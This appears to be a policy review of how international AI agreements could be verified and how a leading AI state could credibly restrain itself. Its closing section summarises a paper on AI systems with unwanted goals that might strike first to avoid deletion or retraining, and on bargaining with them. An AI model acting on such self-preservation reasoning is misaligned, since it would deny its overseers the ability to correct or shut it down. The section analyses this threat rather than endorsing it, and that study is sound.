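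Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of progress. The proposed treaty would therefore also restrict research into better training methods. Inspectors would have to enforce this restriction mainly through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

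Developers can also improve models without larger training runs. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl reported in October 2025, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, that most of that year's gains in mathematics and science had come from such improvements. A year later METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, studied why progress had sped up at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. A cap on training compute would still hold a developer back, but a state could keep improving its AI while staying under the cap.

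### An agreement to declare large training runs

Daley analyzes a more modest agreement between the United States and China, in which each country would declare in advance any training run above a certain size. An undeclared run above that size would be a violation, but neither country would have to stop developing AI. Each would get some warning of what the other was doing, so both might avoid having to react to surprises. Daley assumes that both governments want this, which is plausible only while neither expects a small lead to become permanent, because a state that expected to win outright would be worse off if it gave its rival warning.

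Laboratories, cloud companies and operators of large data centres would keep records that are hard to alter. A joint secretariat would compare the records with inventories of chips and ask to visit a site if the two did not match. The governments would agree beforehand on what counts as a serious breach and what happens after one.

The records would reveal more than whether a country is complying, as in the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman describe. A rival might learn how quickly the country can bring chips into use, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work. Even a series of totals might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. The rival could also store the data and use better AI to extract more from them later.

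Daley argues that these problems feed each other in a loop:

1. A state that fears exposure restricts what monitors can see.
2. The monitors are left with more doubt about whether it is complying.
3. Politicians and agencies whose consent the agreement needs cite that doubt and demand stronger proof.
4. Stronger proof requires more intrusive monitoring, which adds to the fear of exposure.

Better monitoring technology can make agreement harder. Suppose a deal works only if monitors would catch at least half of all undeclared training runs, and the data that a state shares lets them catch 40 per cent. New software raises this to 60 per cent, but it also extracts military secrets from the same data. If the state then shares half as much to protect those secrets, and detection falls in proportion, the monitors catch only 30 per cent.

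Daley proposes slowing the loop with a requirement he calls *filterability*. The monitoring system should separate evidence of compliance from everything else, and the monitored state should be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state. He also wants experts from both sides to jointly test possible ways of cheating, so that opponents cannot produce a new technical objection whenever agreement is near. Nuclear test-ban scientists did similar work, but it took them two decades.

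No AI agreement has yet tested Daley's loop, but the history of arms control suggests that governments can escape it, as the superpowers did when they settled for narrower inspections in the INF Treaty. Unlike missiles, however, AI systems become three times easier to build every year, so a limit on compute might not stay useful for as long as those inspections did.

Timing matters more in verifying limits on AI than in most arms control. If monitors discover a forbidden training run after the developer has finished the model and copied it, they can report the violation but not reverse it. Daley therefore wants monitors to receive records during training, with a quick way to challenge suspicious records and penalties that start small, such as extra inspections or loss of market access.

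### Accounting for the chips

Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. This needs no new technology and could start immediately if governments let inspectors in. Finding out what the chips are being used for is harder. Power use alone is probably a poor guide, because a state could disguise one kind of computing as another.

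One answer is *compute accounting*, in which an operator shows that it has no spare chip time for a forbidden training run. A data centre with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm the jobs that used 95 per cent of them, the remaining 360,000 are unexplained, which is equivalent to 500 chips running all month. That gap may be too small to matter at one data centre, but ten data centres with the same gap would have the equivalent of 5,000 unexplained chips, and developers are learning to train one model across many sites.

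Inspectors could confirm that a declared job is genuine by repeating parts of it on other machines, but both governments would have to trust those machines with their secrets. A cruder method, restricting the connections between groups of chips, avoids this problem because inspectors would need to see only the cables, not the code. A group of 128 chips, for example, might have enough outside bandwidth to answer users' questions but too little to take part efficiently in a large training run.

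Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford, describe a way to check the computing itself without revealing it to the other side:

1. While a data centre works, its chips or special network devices produce a short code from the data passing through. The code does not reveal the data, but it will no longer match if anyone changes them.
2. The operator later sends the data, in encrypted form, to a neutral data centre that both governments have helped to build and inspect.
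3. Computers there confirm that the data match the code. They then run tests, some of which the operator has not seen.
4. Only the results leave the building.

Harack and colleagues conclude that governments cannot yet verify rules about what data centres compute but probably could within a few years if they made a serious effort. Network devices might take several months to develop and install, while new security features inside the chips would take several years. Inspectors cannot check the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Even after five years of work, the prospects for verifying limits on AI-enabled weapons would be poor.

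Their optimism about data centres is more persuasive because their assumptions are pessimistic: that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, that methods may improve quickly, and that a treaty may have to cover even the secret work of armies and intelligence agencies. But a neutral data centre can check only the computing sent to it. Intelligence agencies would still have to look for hidden sites, and the design depends on governments being willing to pay for it.

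Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, try to reduce the reliance on any one method. They propose six layers, each of which could eventually verify compliance alone:

- security features inside the chips
- devices that intercept data moving between chips
- sensors that measure things such as power use, to check that declared jobs add up
- programmes to protect and reward whistleblowers
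- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

If three layers each had an even chance of catching a secret project, and their failures were unrelated, together they would catch it seven times in eight. But their failures might be related, because a hidden site with unrecorded chips and loyal staff could escape the devices, the interviews and the whistleblower programme.

Baker and colleagues consider the layers that depend on people to be the closest to ready, though their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. States could probably get around the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress. The proposal covers only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months. That gives inspectors time to notice a large training run, but it leaves out smaller projects that may become dangerous as methods improve.

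### Guarantees built into the hardware

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose fitting AI chips with a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could confirm what the chip had done or refuse to run forbidden jobs. Rival states would have to trust the processor, so they might design it together or require every job to pass through two processors, one from each side.

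Factories would need inspection too. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one device in a thousand in detail. If someone had tampered with 1,000 devices, a random sample of that size would include at least one of them 63 per cent of the time. The chance falls to about 10 per cent for 100 devices and almost zero for a single device. Testing at this rate might be enough to stop a large secret training run, which needs many chips, but one compromised device could be enough to steal a powerful model.

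They also argue that such an agreement could be stable. In their model, two states can keep the agreement or race to dominate AI, and a race might end in catastrophe for both. They calculate that a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe could be enough to keep both states in the agreement if winning is worth about 1.5 times as much as keeping the existing balance of power and whoever breaks the agreement first wins at most 75 per cent of the time.

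A rough calculation values the existing balance at 1, winning at 1.5, and both losing and catastrophe at 0. Suppose breaking the agreement first carries a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe and, if catastrophe is avoided, a 75 per cent chance of winning. Breaking it is then worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, almost the same as keeping it. If catastrophe is worse than losing, keeping it is clearly better. But if winning is worth three times as much as the existing balance, the chance of catastrophe would have to be at least 56 per cent for keeping the agreement to be the better choice.

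Suspicion makes the agreement more fragile. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20 per cent. Breaking the agreement first is then worth 0.8 × 0.75 × 1.5 = 0.9, and the other side is left with 0.8 × 0.25 × 1.5 = 0.3. If a state thinks its rival will break the agreement first with probability d, keeping the agreement is worth 1 − 0.7d. This exceeds 0.9 only if d is below one in seven. So even a state that would rather keep the agreement needs evidence that its rival is unlikely to cheat.

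Aarne and Petrie expect an agreement that relies on verification to be more stable than one in which chips enforce the rules automatically. A state that detects cheating under a verification agreement can start racing at once. Under automatic enforcement, a state that had secretly learned to disable the restrictions could pull ahead while its rival's chips were still restricted. Automatic enforcement would be safer if a few hours of cheating could bring a decisive advantage, which they thought implausible in 2025. Under either system, a government might also report that chips had gone missing, and inspectors could not easily tell whether they had been lost or secretly stockpiled.

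### A treaty in stages

Scher and colleagues describe one way in which the United States and China might work up to their proposed treaty:

| Stage | What the two countries do | What each can see of the other |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Issue a joint declaration and begin tracking chips | Limited declarations about chips and research |
| 2 | Open secure channels and give notice of major training runs | Yearly confidential reports on powerful systems and on where data centres are |
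| 3 | Negotiate limits and test ways to check how chips are used | Whatever the trials reveal |
| 4 | Bring the limits on training and research into force | Chips in monitored buildings, with inspectors on site |
| 5 and 6 | Solve the safety problems, then build superintelligence | Continued monitoring |

Daley's agreement resembles the second stage. The first two stages require states to give up little, so a state that meant to cheat later could still take part. The fourth requires far more, especially from the United States, which would give up its lead in AI. A trust bottleneck is therefore most likely just before the fourth stage. The trials in the third stage could show that the tools work, but not that either government would let inspectors use them on a site it wanted to hide.

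Once the treaty was in force, a country that raised a concern would get an acknowledgement within 36 hours and an explanation within five days. It could also ask for a surprise inspection, and if the treaty's council called for one, the suspected country would have to open the site within 24 hours. But the council would decide by consensus, and at first its only members would be the United States and China, so as drafted, either could apparently block an inspection on its own territory. Each would also run its own intelligence efforts, which the other could not veto.

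The treaty would let countries keep their chips so that people could go on using existing AI. A country that expelled the inspectors would therefore already have the machines it needed for a breakout. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them might delay a breakout by a further decade or more, but at a much higher cost. Scher and colleagues rely instead on enforcement, starting with sanctions and allowing sabotage or military strikes as a last resort. China and the United States both have nuclear weapons, so each might doubt that the other would carry out such a threat.

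### What is ready and what is untested

The designs differ in how soon they might reveal cheating and how much governments would have to build first:

| Design | When it might reveal cheating | What could start now | What is unbuilt or unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared training runs | During the run, if records arrive continuously | Voluntary declarations and joint tests | Records that reveal only compliance |
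| Inspections and chip accounting | Soon after chips leave a site, but later for a false job record | Visits, chip counts and cameras | Repeating secret jobs on machines that both sides trust |
| Neutral data centre | After whatever delay the governments negotiate | Use of security features on some existing chips | The data centre itself, and network devices on a large scale |
| Six layers | Whenever a device, a witness or a spy reveals it | Whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence | Most of the technical layers |
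| Hardware guarantees | Almost at once, if checks run continuously | Interim standards based on existing security chips | Processors and cases that rival states would trust |
| Treaty in stages | Within a day of a decision to inspect a suspected site | Declarations and chip tracking | Checks on research, and enforcement against a great power |

None of these times includes the weeks or months that a government might spend deciding how to respond.

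Researchers have begun to test individual tools. Daley cites a study that measured how much information leaked in six narrow verification tasks and found a way to reduce it. This is evidence that engineers can measure the trade-off between verification and secrecy. But the study did not test a complete monitoring system against a hostile state, which could combine the leaked information with satellite images, power data and spying.

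Some commercial chips already offer *confidential computing*, which lets two parties run agreed code on private data and see only the result. Harack and colleagues think this could allow verification to start quickly on part of the world's AI chips. Scher and Thiergart warned in 2024 that existing chips might not withstand an attack by a well-funded government. Confidential computing may therefore be a poor basis for an arms agreement, even if it protects one company's data from another.

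### An outside evaluator at Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is a small, real example of the problem. From August to October 2026, METR staff examined the company's internal data and interviewed its researchers to find out how much AI was speeding up AI research. They estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a likely range of 1.5 to 2.8, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

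Access to internal data also let METR correct the public record. METR compared a risk report that Anthropic published in August with a private version and other data, and found that the public report understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Outsiders could not have discovered this from the published report alone.

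Readers of METR's assessment face a similar limit. METR was free to publish its overall conclusions about risk, but Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that Anthropic removed much of the evidence METR had found most informative, including an analysis of what might slow further progress. That analysis would have helped readers judge whether the acceleration would continue, but it might also have helped a rival speed up.

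Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said the redacted details were commercially sensitive and risked "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. METR warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement more than was ideal, according to a German translation of its summary in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*.

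A trusted evaluator can therefore pass on a conclusion without sharing all the evidence behind it. But the conditions were unusually favourable, because Anthropic had invited METR and chose what to redact, and METR was measuring the speed of known work rather than searching for a hidden project. A government would be less willing to accept a redacted report about a military rival, especially as both METR and Anthropic's own researchers were unsure how to interpret much of the evidence.

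### Proposals to slow down

AI companies have begun to ask for limits. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development, and the leaders of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Two days later President Trump called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

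On 30 November Amodei set out five elements for an American law:

- Companies would assess the risks before training or using advanced models, including inside the company.
- Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside companies with access similar to an employee's.
- Companies would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors.
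- The government could block training or use if a model's abilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not kept up.

Anthropic has already taken some of these steps. It moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (how reliably the model does what its developers intend). It also plans to try its own waiting period of only 14 days, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Amodei said the company would delay training further if it was not satisfied with its progress by January, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026).

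Outsiders would find it hard to verify a waiting period by watching data centres, because the same chips could be used to serve customers or to help with research. Evaluators inside the company could check who was using the new model and for what. The evaluators, the third element of Amodei's plan, are therefore important to the fourth, the waiting period.

Some critics think the plan is too weak. Representative Greg Casar wants a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Amodei considers a pause or ban infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. A ban might be simpler to state than a set of delays, but inspectors would still need to find secret projects and decide which systems counted as superintelligent.

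Others suspect the companies' motives. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would ruin them. The companies may be seeking *regulatory capture*, or shaping the rules to suit themselves, since large developers can afford delays and evaluators more easily than small ones.

A draft bill that Anthropic showed to lawmakers in October gives some grounds for this worry. The bill would let companies pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result, and would override some state laws, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a rival bill, the Frontier Act, which would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei's November plan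 goes further than the October draft and would let states set stricter rules than the federal minimum. Anthropic would have to obey these rules too, so the plan is more than an attack on competitors, but lawmakers still have reason to let someone else choose the evaluators.

The fear of losing ground to China may be the hardest objection to answer, and Trump has used it to argue for lighter rules. Amodei's answer is to block exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and cut off its remote access to data centres, so that American companies can be more careful without falling behind. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. On that estimate, two or three consecutive full waiting periods could use up the lead, though companies could keep improving their models in other ways while they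 waited. American agencies and licensed evaluators would do the checking, so China would have to trust them that American companies had slowed down.

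## Whether the side that pulls ahead in AI can bind itself

If one country's AI improves much faster than everyone else's, its rivals grow weaker by comparison and can become vulnerable, even though they still have all their weapons and laboratories. They then face the choice in Fearon's account of preventive war, between fighting while they still can and trusting a country that will soon be able to dictate terms.

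In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could earn that trust. Its rivals would most fear it gaining a *decisive strategic advantage*, the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest do not assume that AI can provide this. But a rival that believed it could might attack first, even at some risk of nuclear war, so the United States would have a selfish reason to reassure its rivals. At times during the Cold War, it similarly designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war.

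Two obstacles make it hard for the leading side to bind itself. The first is that the penalties it could accept today look small compared with what it could gain later. A fine or a loss of reputation that would hurt the United States now might mean little once AI had made the country far richer and stronger.

The second obstacle is that intentions change, because new leaders take office and power may change those already there. Patell and Guest show that a rival can tolerate little doubt of this kind. If the rival thinks domination would be 20 times as bad for it as a preventive war, it will hold back only while it puts the chance of domination at 5 per cent or less. A penalty large enough to restrain even an aggressive president would still work if intentions changed, so this obstacle matters most when the penalty is too small.

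### Kinds of commitment

Suppose a preventive war would leave each side 10 units worse off. An aggressive American government would gain 100 units from dominating its rivals, while a restrained one would gain nothing. The rivals cannot tell which kind of government they face.

*Tying hands* means arranging to be penalized later if one breaks a promise. A president could publicly vow to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that voters and foreign governments would punish a breach. In this example, the penalty would have to be at least 100 to stop an aggressive government. But voters may forgive a broken promise to an adversary if their own country gains from it, and foreign governments may no longer be able to punish the breach.

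*Sunk costs* are costs that a state incurs immediately, whatever it does later. A state that mobilizes its troops in a crisis incurs such a cost to show that it is serious. Sunk costs are a poor way to show restraint, because an aggressive government would accept any cost that a restrained one would. The restrained government would accept a cost of up to 10 to avoid the war, while the aggressive one would accept up to 110, because it would avoid the war and then gain 100 from domination.

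*Instalment costs*, such as the upkeep of a military base in an ally's territory, come due later but are just as unconditional, and they fail for the same reason.

*Reducible costs* are costs that a state pays up front and can partly recover by doing what it said it would. A government that builds bomb shelters to show it is ready to fight recovers some of the expense if war comes, because fewer of its people die. To show restraint, the United States would need to pay a cost that it could recover by keeping the peace, such as a deposit that it would lose if it attacked. The deposit would have to be worth at least 100.

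*Foreclosure guarantees* remove the option altogether. The United States might build only AI that cannot design decisive weapons, or that refuses to do so whoever asks. Developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and rivals would have to be sure that no unrestricted system existed in secret. Ordinary research might also produce a weapon by accident. Since AI helps build its successors, each generation would have to pass the restriction on to the next. Patell and Guest warn that goals that persist in this way would be hard to correct if they were wrong.

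Some weaker measures could begin now. The government could appoint officials with a record of restraint, have developers write respect for sovereignty into the documents that set out how their models should behave, and give Congress more control over first strikes. The wording of any law on first strikes would matter. A 2014 bill on war powers covered only combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but an attack by AI-designed weapons might involve no troops and be over within days.

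### Deposits, shields and cut-off switches

Patell and Guest also describe three mechanisms that they call speculative and that no government would accept today.

The first is *escrow*, in which a third party holds the deposit. If the United States got its deposit back on a fixed date, it could wait until then and attack. Patell and Guest therefore suggest depositing AI chips in a country over which the United States has little control. Americans could keep using the chips remotely, so the deposit could stay there indefinitely, and the host could destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. The United States might try to recover the chips by force, but it would have to strike the host and its own rival at the same time.

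The right size for the deposit would be hard to set, because AI might make chips cheap. Patell and Guest suggest increasing the deposit as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical treasures. Using a host creates another commitment problem, since the host could seize the chips or copy the models running on them even while the United States kept its word.

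*Active shields* are weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. They would have to make up most of the American arsenal, and rivals would need proof that nobody could remove the restriction. Each side would also want to fool the sensors, the United States by faking an attack on itself and its rivals by hiding a real one. A missile that shuts down when it enters a rival's airspace would be simpler, because it only has to detect its own location. But it could not be used to retaliate, so a state that relied on such missiles would weaken its own deterrent.

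*Automatic degradation* would use a machine to punish a first strike. A switch might cut the power to American military data centres when it detected an American attack, much as UN sanctions on Iran could return without a new vote. However, a rival might forge evidence of an attack to disable American defences. Letting officials override the switch would prevent this, but it would also let an aggressive government avoid the punishment. The United States could also build new systems without the switch.

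### A certain lead and an uncertain one

If rivals were sure that the United States would gain a lasting decisive advantage and want to use it, almost nothing available today would reassure them. Patell and Guest think that many policies together with technical breakthroughs might. Their arguments suggest this division:

| Measure | If the lead is certain and lasting | If rivals are unsure |
|---|---|---|
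| Public promises, appointments and laws | Weak, because nobody may be able to punish a breach | Can lower a rival's fear enough to matter |
| Sunk and instalment costs | Fail, because an aggressive state would pay them too | Add a little weight to public promises |
| Escrow | Works only if the deposit keeps its value and nobody can retake it | Can buy time for talks or for rivals to catch up |
| Active shields | Could work if they covered nearly all weapons, old and new | Help even if they only make a first strike likelier to fail |
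| Automatic degradation | Could work if nobody could override or replace it | Adds to the cost of attacking |
| Foreclosure guarantees | Would remove the danger, but nobody can yet build or verify them | Partial versions show good intentions |

Uncertainty makes the rival easier to reassure, because several things would all have to go wrong for it. Suppose it sees a 30 per cent chance that AI can provide a decisive advantage, a 50 per cent chance that the United States would get it first, and a 40 per cent chance that the United States would then use it. The danger is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.4, or 6 per cent, just above the 5 per cent that the rival can tolerate. Measures that cut the chance of use from 40 to 30 per cent would lower the danger to 4.5 per cent and prevent a war. If the rival were certain that AI can provide a decisive advantage and that the United States would get it first, the measures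 would have to cut the chance of use to 5 per cent.

A temporary lead is also easier to live with than a permanent one, because the promise has to hold only until rivals catch up.

### Balance, sabotage or an agreement first

The leading state could instead avoid pulling far ahead. Keeping capabilities balanced would reduce the shift in power that can lead to war under Powell's condition, and rivals would not have to trust American intentions. But the United States would have to give up much of its lead, and both sides would have to measure each other's progress well enough to know that the balance was holding.

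In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect rivals to rely on threats. They argue that any state that tries to dominate through AI must expect others to sabotage the project, a standoff they call *mutual assured AI malfunction*. A rival might begin by spying, then quietly corrupt a training run, then launch a cyberattack on the cooling or power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. A large underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build and would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

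To maintain the standoff, Hendrycks and colleagues want states to make clear which acts would bring which response, to build data centres far from cities, and to agree not to fortify them, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They also suggest off-switches that states control jointly, and inspections so that nobody attacks a data centre that is only serving customers.

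Unlike promises, sabotage lets a rival act before the balance of power has shifted, but it also has serious weaknesses. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that stability requires each side to see enough of the other's work and to be able to sabotage it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if better defences made covert sabotage fail, only the threat of missiles would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. Inspections that help spare harmless sites from sabotage could also show an attacker where to strike. A state also gains little by keeping its AI within agreed limits if a nervous rival may sabotage it anyway.

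A third possibility is to reach an agreement before anyone uses such a system. The leader could promise to wait until tests showed that the system did what its developers intended, and then to use it only for agreed purposes. Medical research would probably be easy to accept, but physics would be harder because the same discoveries might produce energy or weapons. The two states could also set up the hardware so that certain computations needed approval from both.

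Such an agreement favours the weaker side while the talks last, because that side can still threaten sanctions or sabotage. Afterwards the agreement has the usual commitment problem. Monitoring training runs could show when a powerful system was nearly ready, but it would reveal much less about what its owner did with it later. Hendrycks and colleagues are sceptical of a voluntary halt because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger it and, without verification, each side would suspect the other of carrying on in secret. Such an agreement would therefore probably need some of Patell and Guest's mechanisms to outlast deployment.

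### How likely is a decisive advantage?

Fearon, whose work on preventive war underlies much of this debate, doubts that AI would shift power enough to cause such a war between nuclear states. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection of essays, he points out that a disarming attack would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden bombs at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them. The defender could add decoys or choose its moves at random. Perfect missile defence would be harder still, and an enemy could respond by smuggling bombs in.

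North Korea's economy is tiny beside America's, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion too dangerous. Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear state conquer another. He worries more that AI will help small groups make biological or chemical weapons.

His argument is strong but limited, since most countries have no nuclear weapons. He also accepts that better AI targeting could push states into costly and dangerous changes to their nuclear forces. Leaders may also act on a false belief. Mueller, in the same collection, stresses that governments' expectations of AI matter more for stability than its actual abilities. He adds that fear alone does not start a war, since leaders must also decide that attacking will work and is worth the consequences. China might prefer to let the United States make the breakthroughs and then copy them.

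Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and colleagues at one end of the debate over preventive war and Burdette and colleagues, including Mueller, at the other. Counting past cases can't settle the question because none closely resembles this one. Fearon gives more detailed reasons for doubting a decisive advantage than anyone gives for expecting one. Still, a small chance of nuclear war may justify the less burdensome kinds of reassurance.

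### A guarantor when nobody is stronger

In Walter's account, a guarantor must have enough force to punish whichever side cheats. No outside power could do that to the United States or China, so any guarantee would have to come from another source.

The weaker side's own nuclear arsenal might hold the leading side to its commitments. This would not depend on foreign troops, who may leave after a few years. But a threat of nuclear retaliation is believable only when a state's survival is at stake, so it would do little to deter sabotage, economic pressure or the breaking of a limit on AI. Mueller notes that a state's vulnerability to punishment reassures a rival only if the rival expects to be able to punish it enough.

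A small country could hold chips in escrow because it would only have to destroy them in time, not defeat the United States. It might give in to bribes or threats, but spreading the chips among several countries would reduce that risk. Mueller suggests that a multinational AI project could also reassure Beijing, even without Chinese members, if America's partners appeared likely to restrain the United States. Congress could provide similar restraint at home, though American law lets a president delay telling it about some covert operations.

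None of these is as strong as the guarantor in Walter's theory. The rival's power to retaliate is the most dependable, because it already exists and does not rely on American goodwill. A leading state that wants others to believe its promises therefore has good reason to leave that power intact, even if AI offers a way to weaken it.

### Bargains between people and AI systems

People and AI systems could also face a commitment problem with each other. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) considers AI that can plan, has goals its owners do not want, and could win or lose a fight with humanity. Its owners can legally delete or retrain it, which gives it a reason to strike first and gives people a reason to shut it down before it does. In the paper's example, each side gets a payoff of 3,000 if both leave the other alone and 1,000 if both attack. If only one attacks, it gets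 5,000 and the other gets 0, so each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does.

A contract between people and AI systems not to attack each other would be worthless, because a successful attack could leave no court to enforce it and nobody to sue. A legal right not to be deleted would also be hard for an AI to believe in, since people would have to give something up to honor it and could repeal it. Salib and Goldstein would instead let AI systems make contracts, own property and sue for damage. An AI might develop a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce a bargain of that size. If each trade gives each side a payoff of 3, after 1,667 trades each has more than the 5,000 it could have won by attacking.

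Salib and Goldstein's arithmetic is less reassuring than it looks, partly because it leaves out impatience. They say that including it would generally just require more trades, but if each trade counts for 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000. Fear is also still a problem, because a side that expects an attack does better by attacking. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, each side needs to think there is at least a 50 per cent chance that the other will cooperate.

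The remedy also depends on people having something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could stay valuable even after AI surpasses people at every task, because AI might do better to spend its time on more valuable work. They accept that the argument fails if human labour becomes worthless, and they do not claim that it covers AI strong enough to overpower humanity reliably. They also assume that nobody knows which trade will be the last. If an AI expected to stop needing people by a certain date, the last-step problem would return. *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* lists open practical questions, including how to verify that an AI has kept its side of a deal, how much to pay it, and how to check that it spends the payment acceptably.
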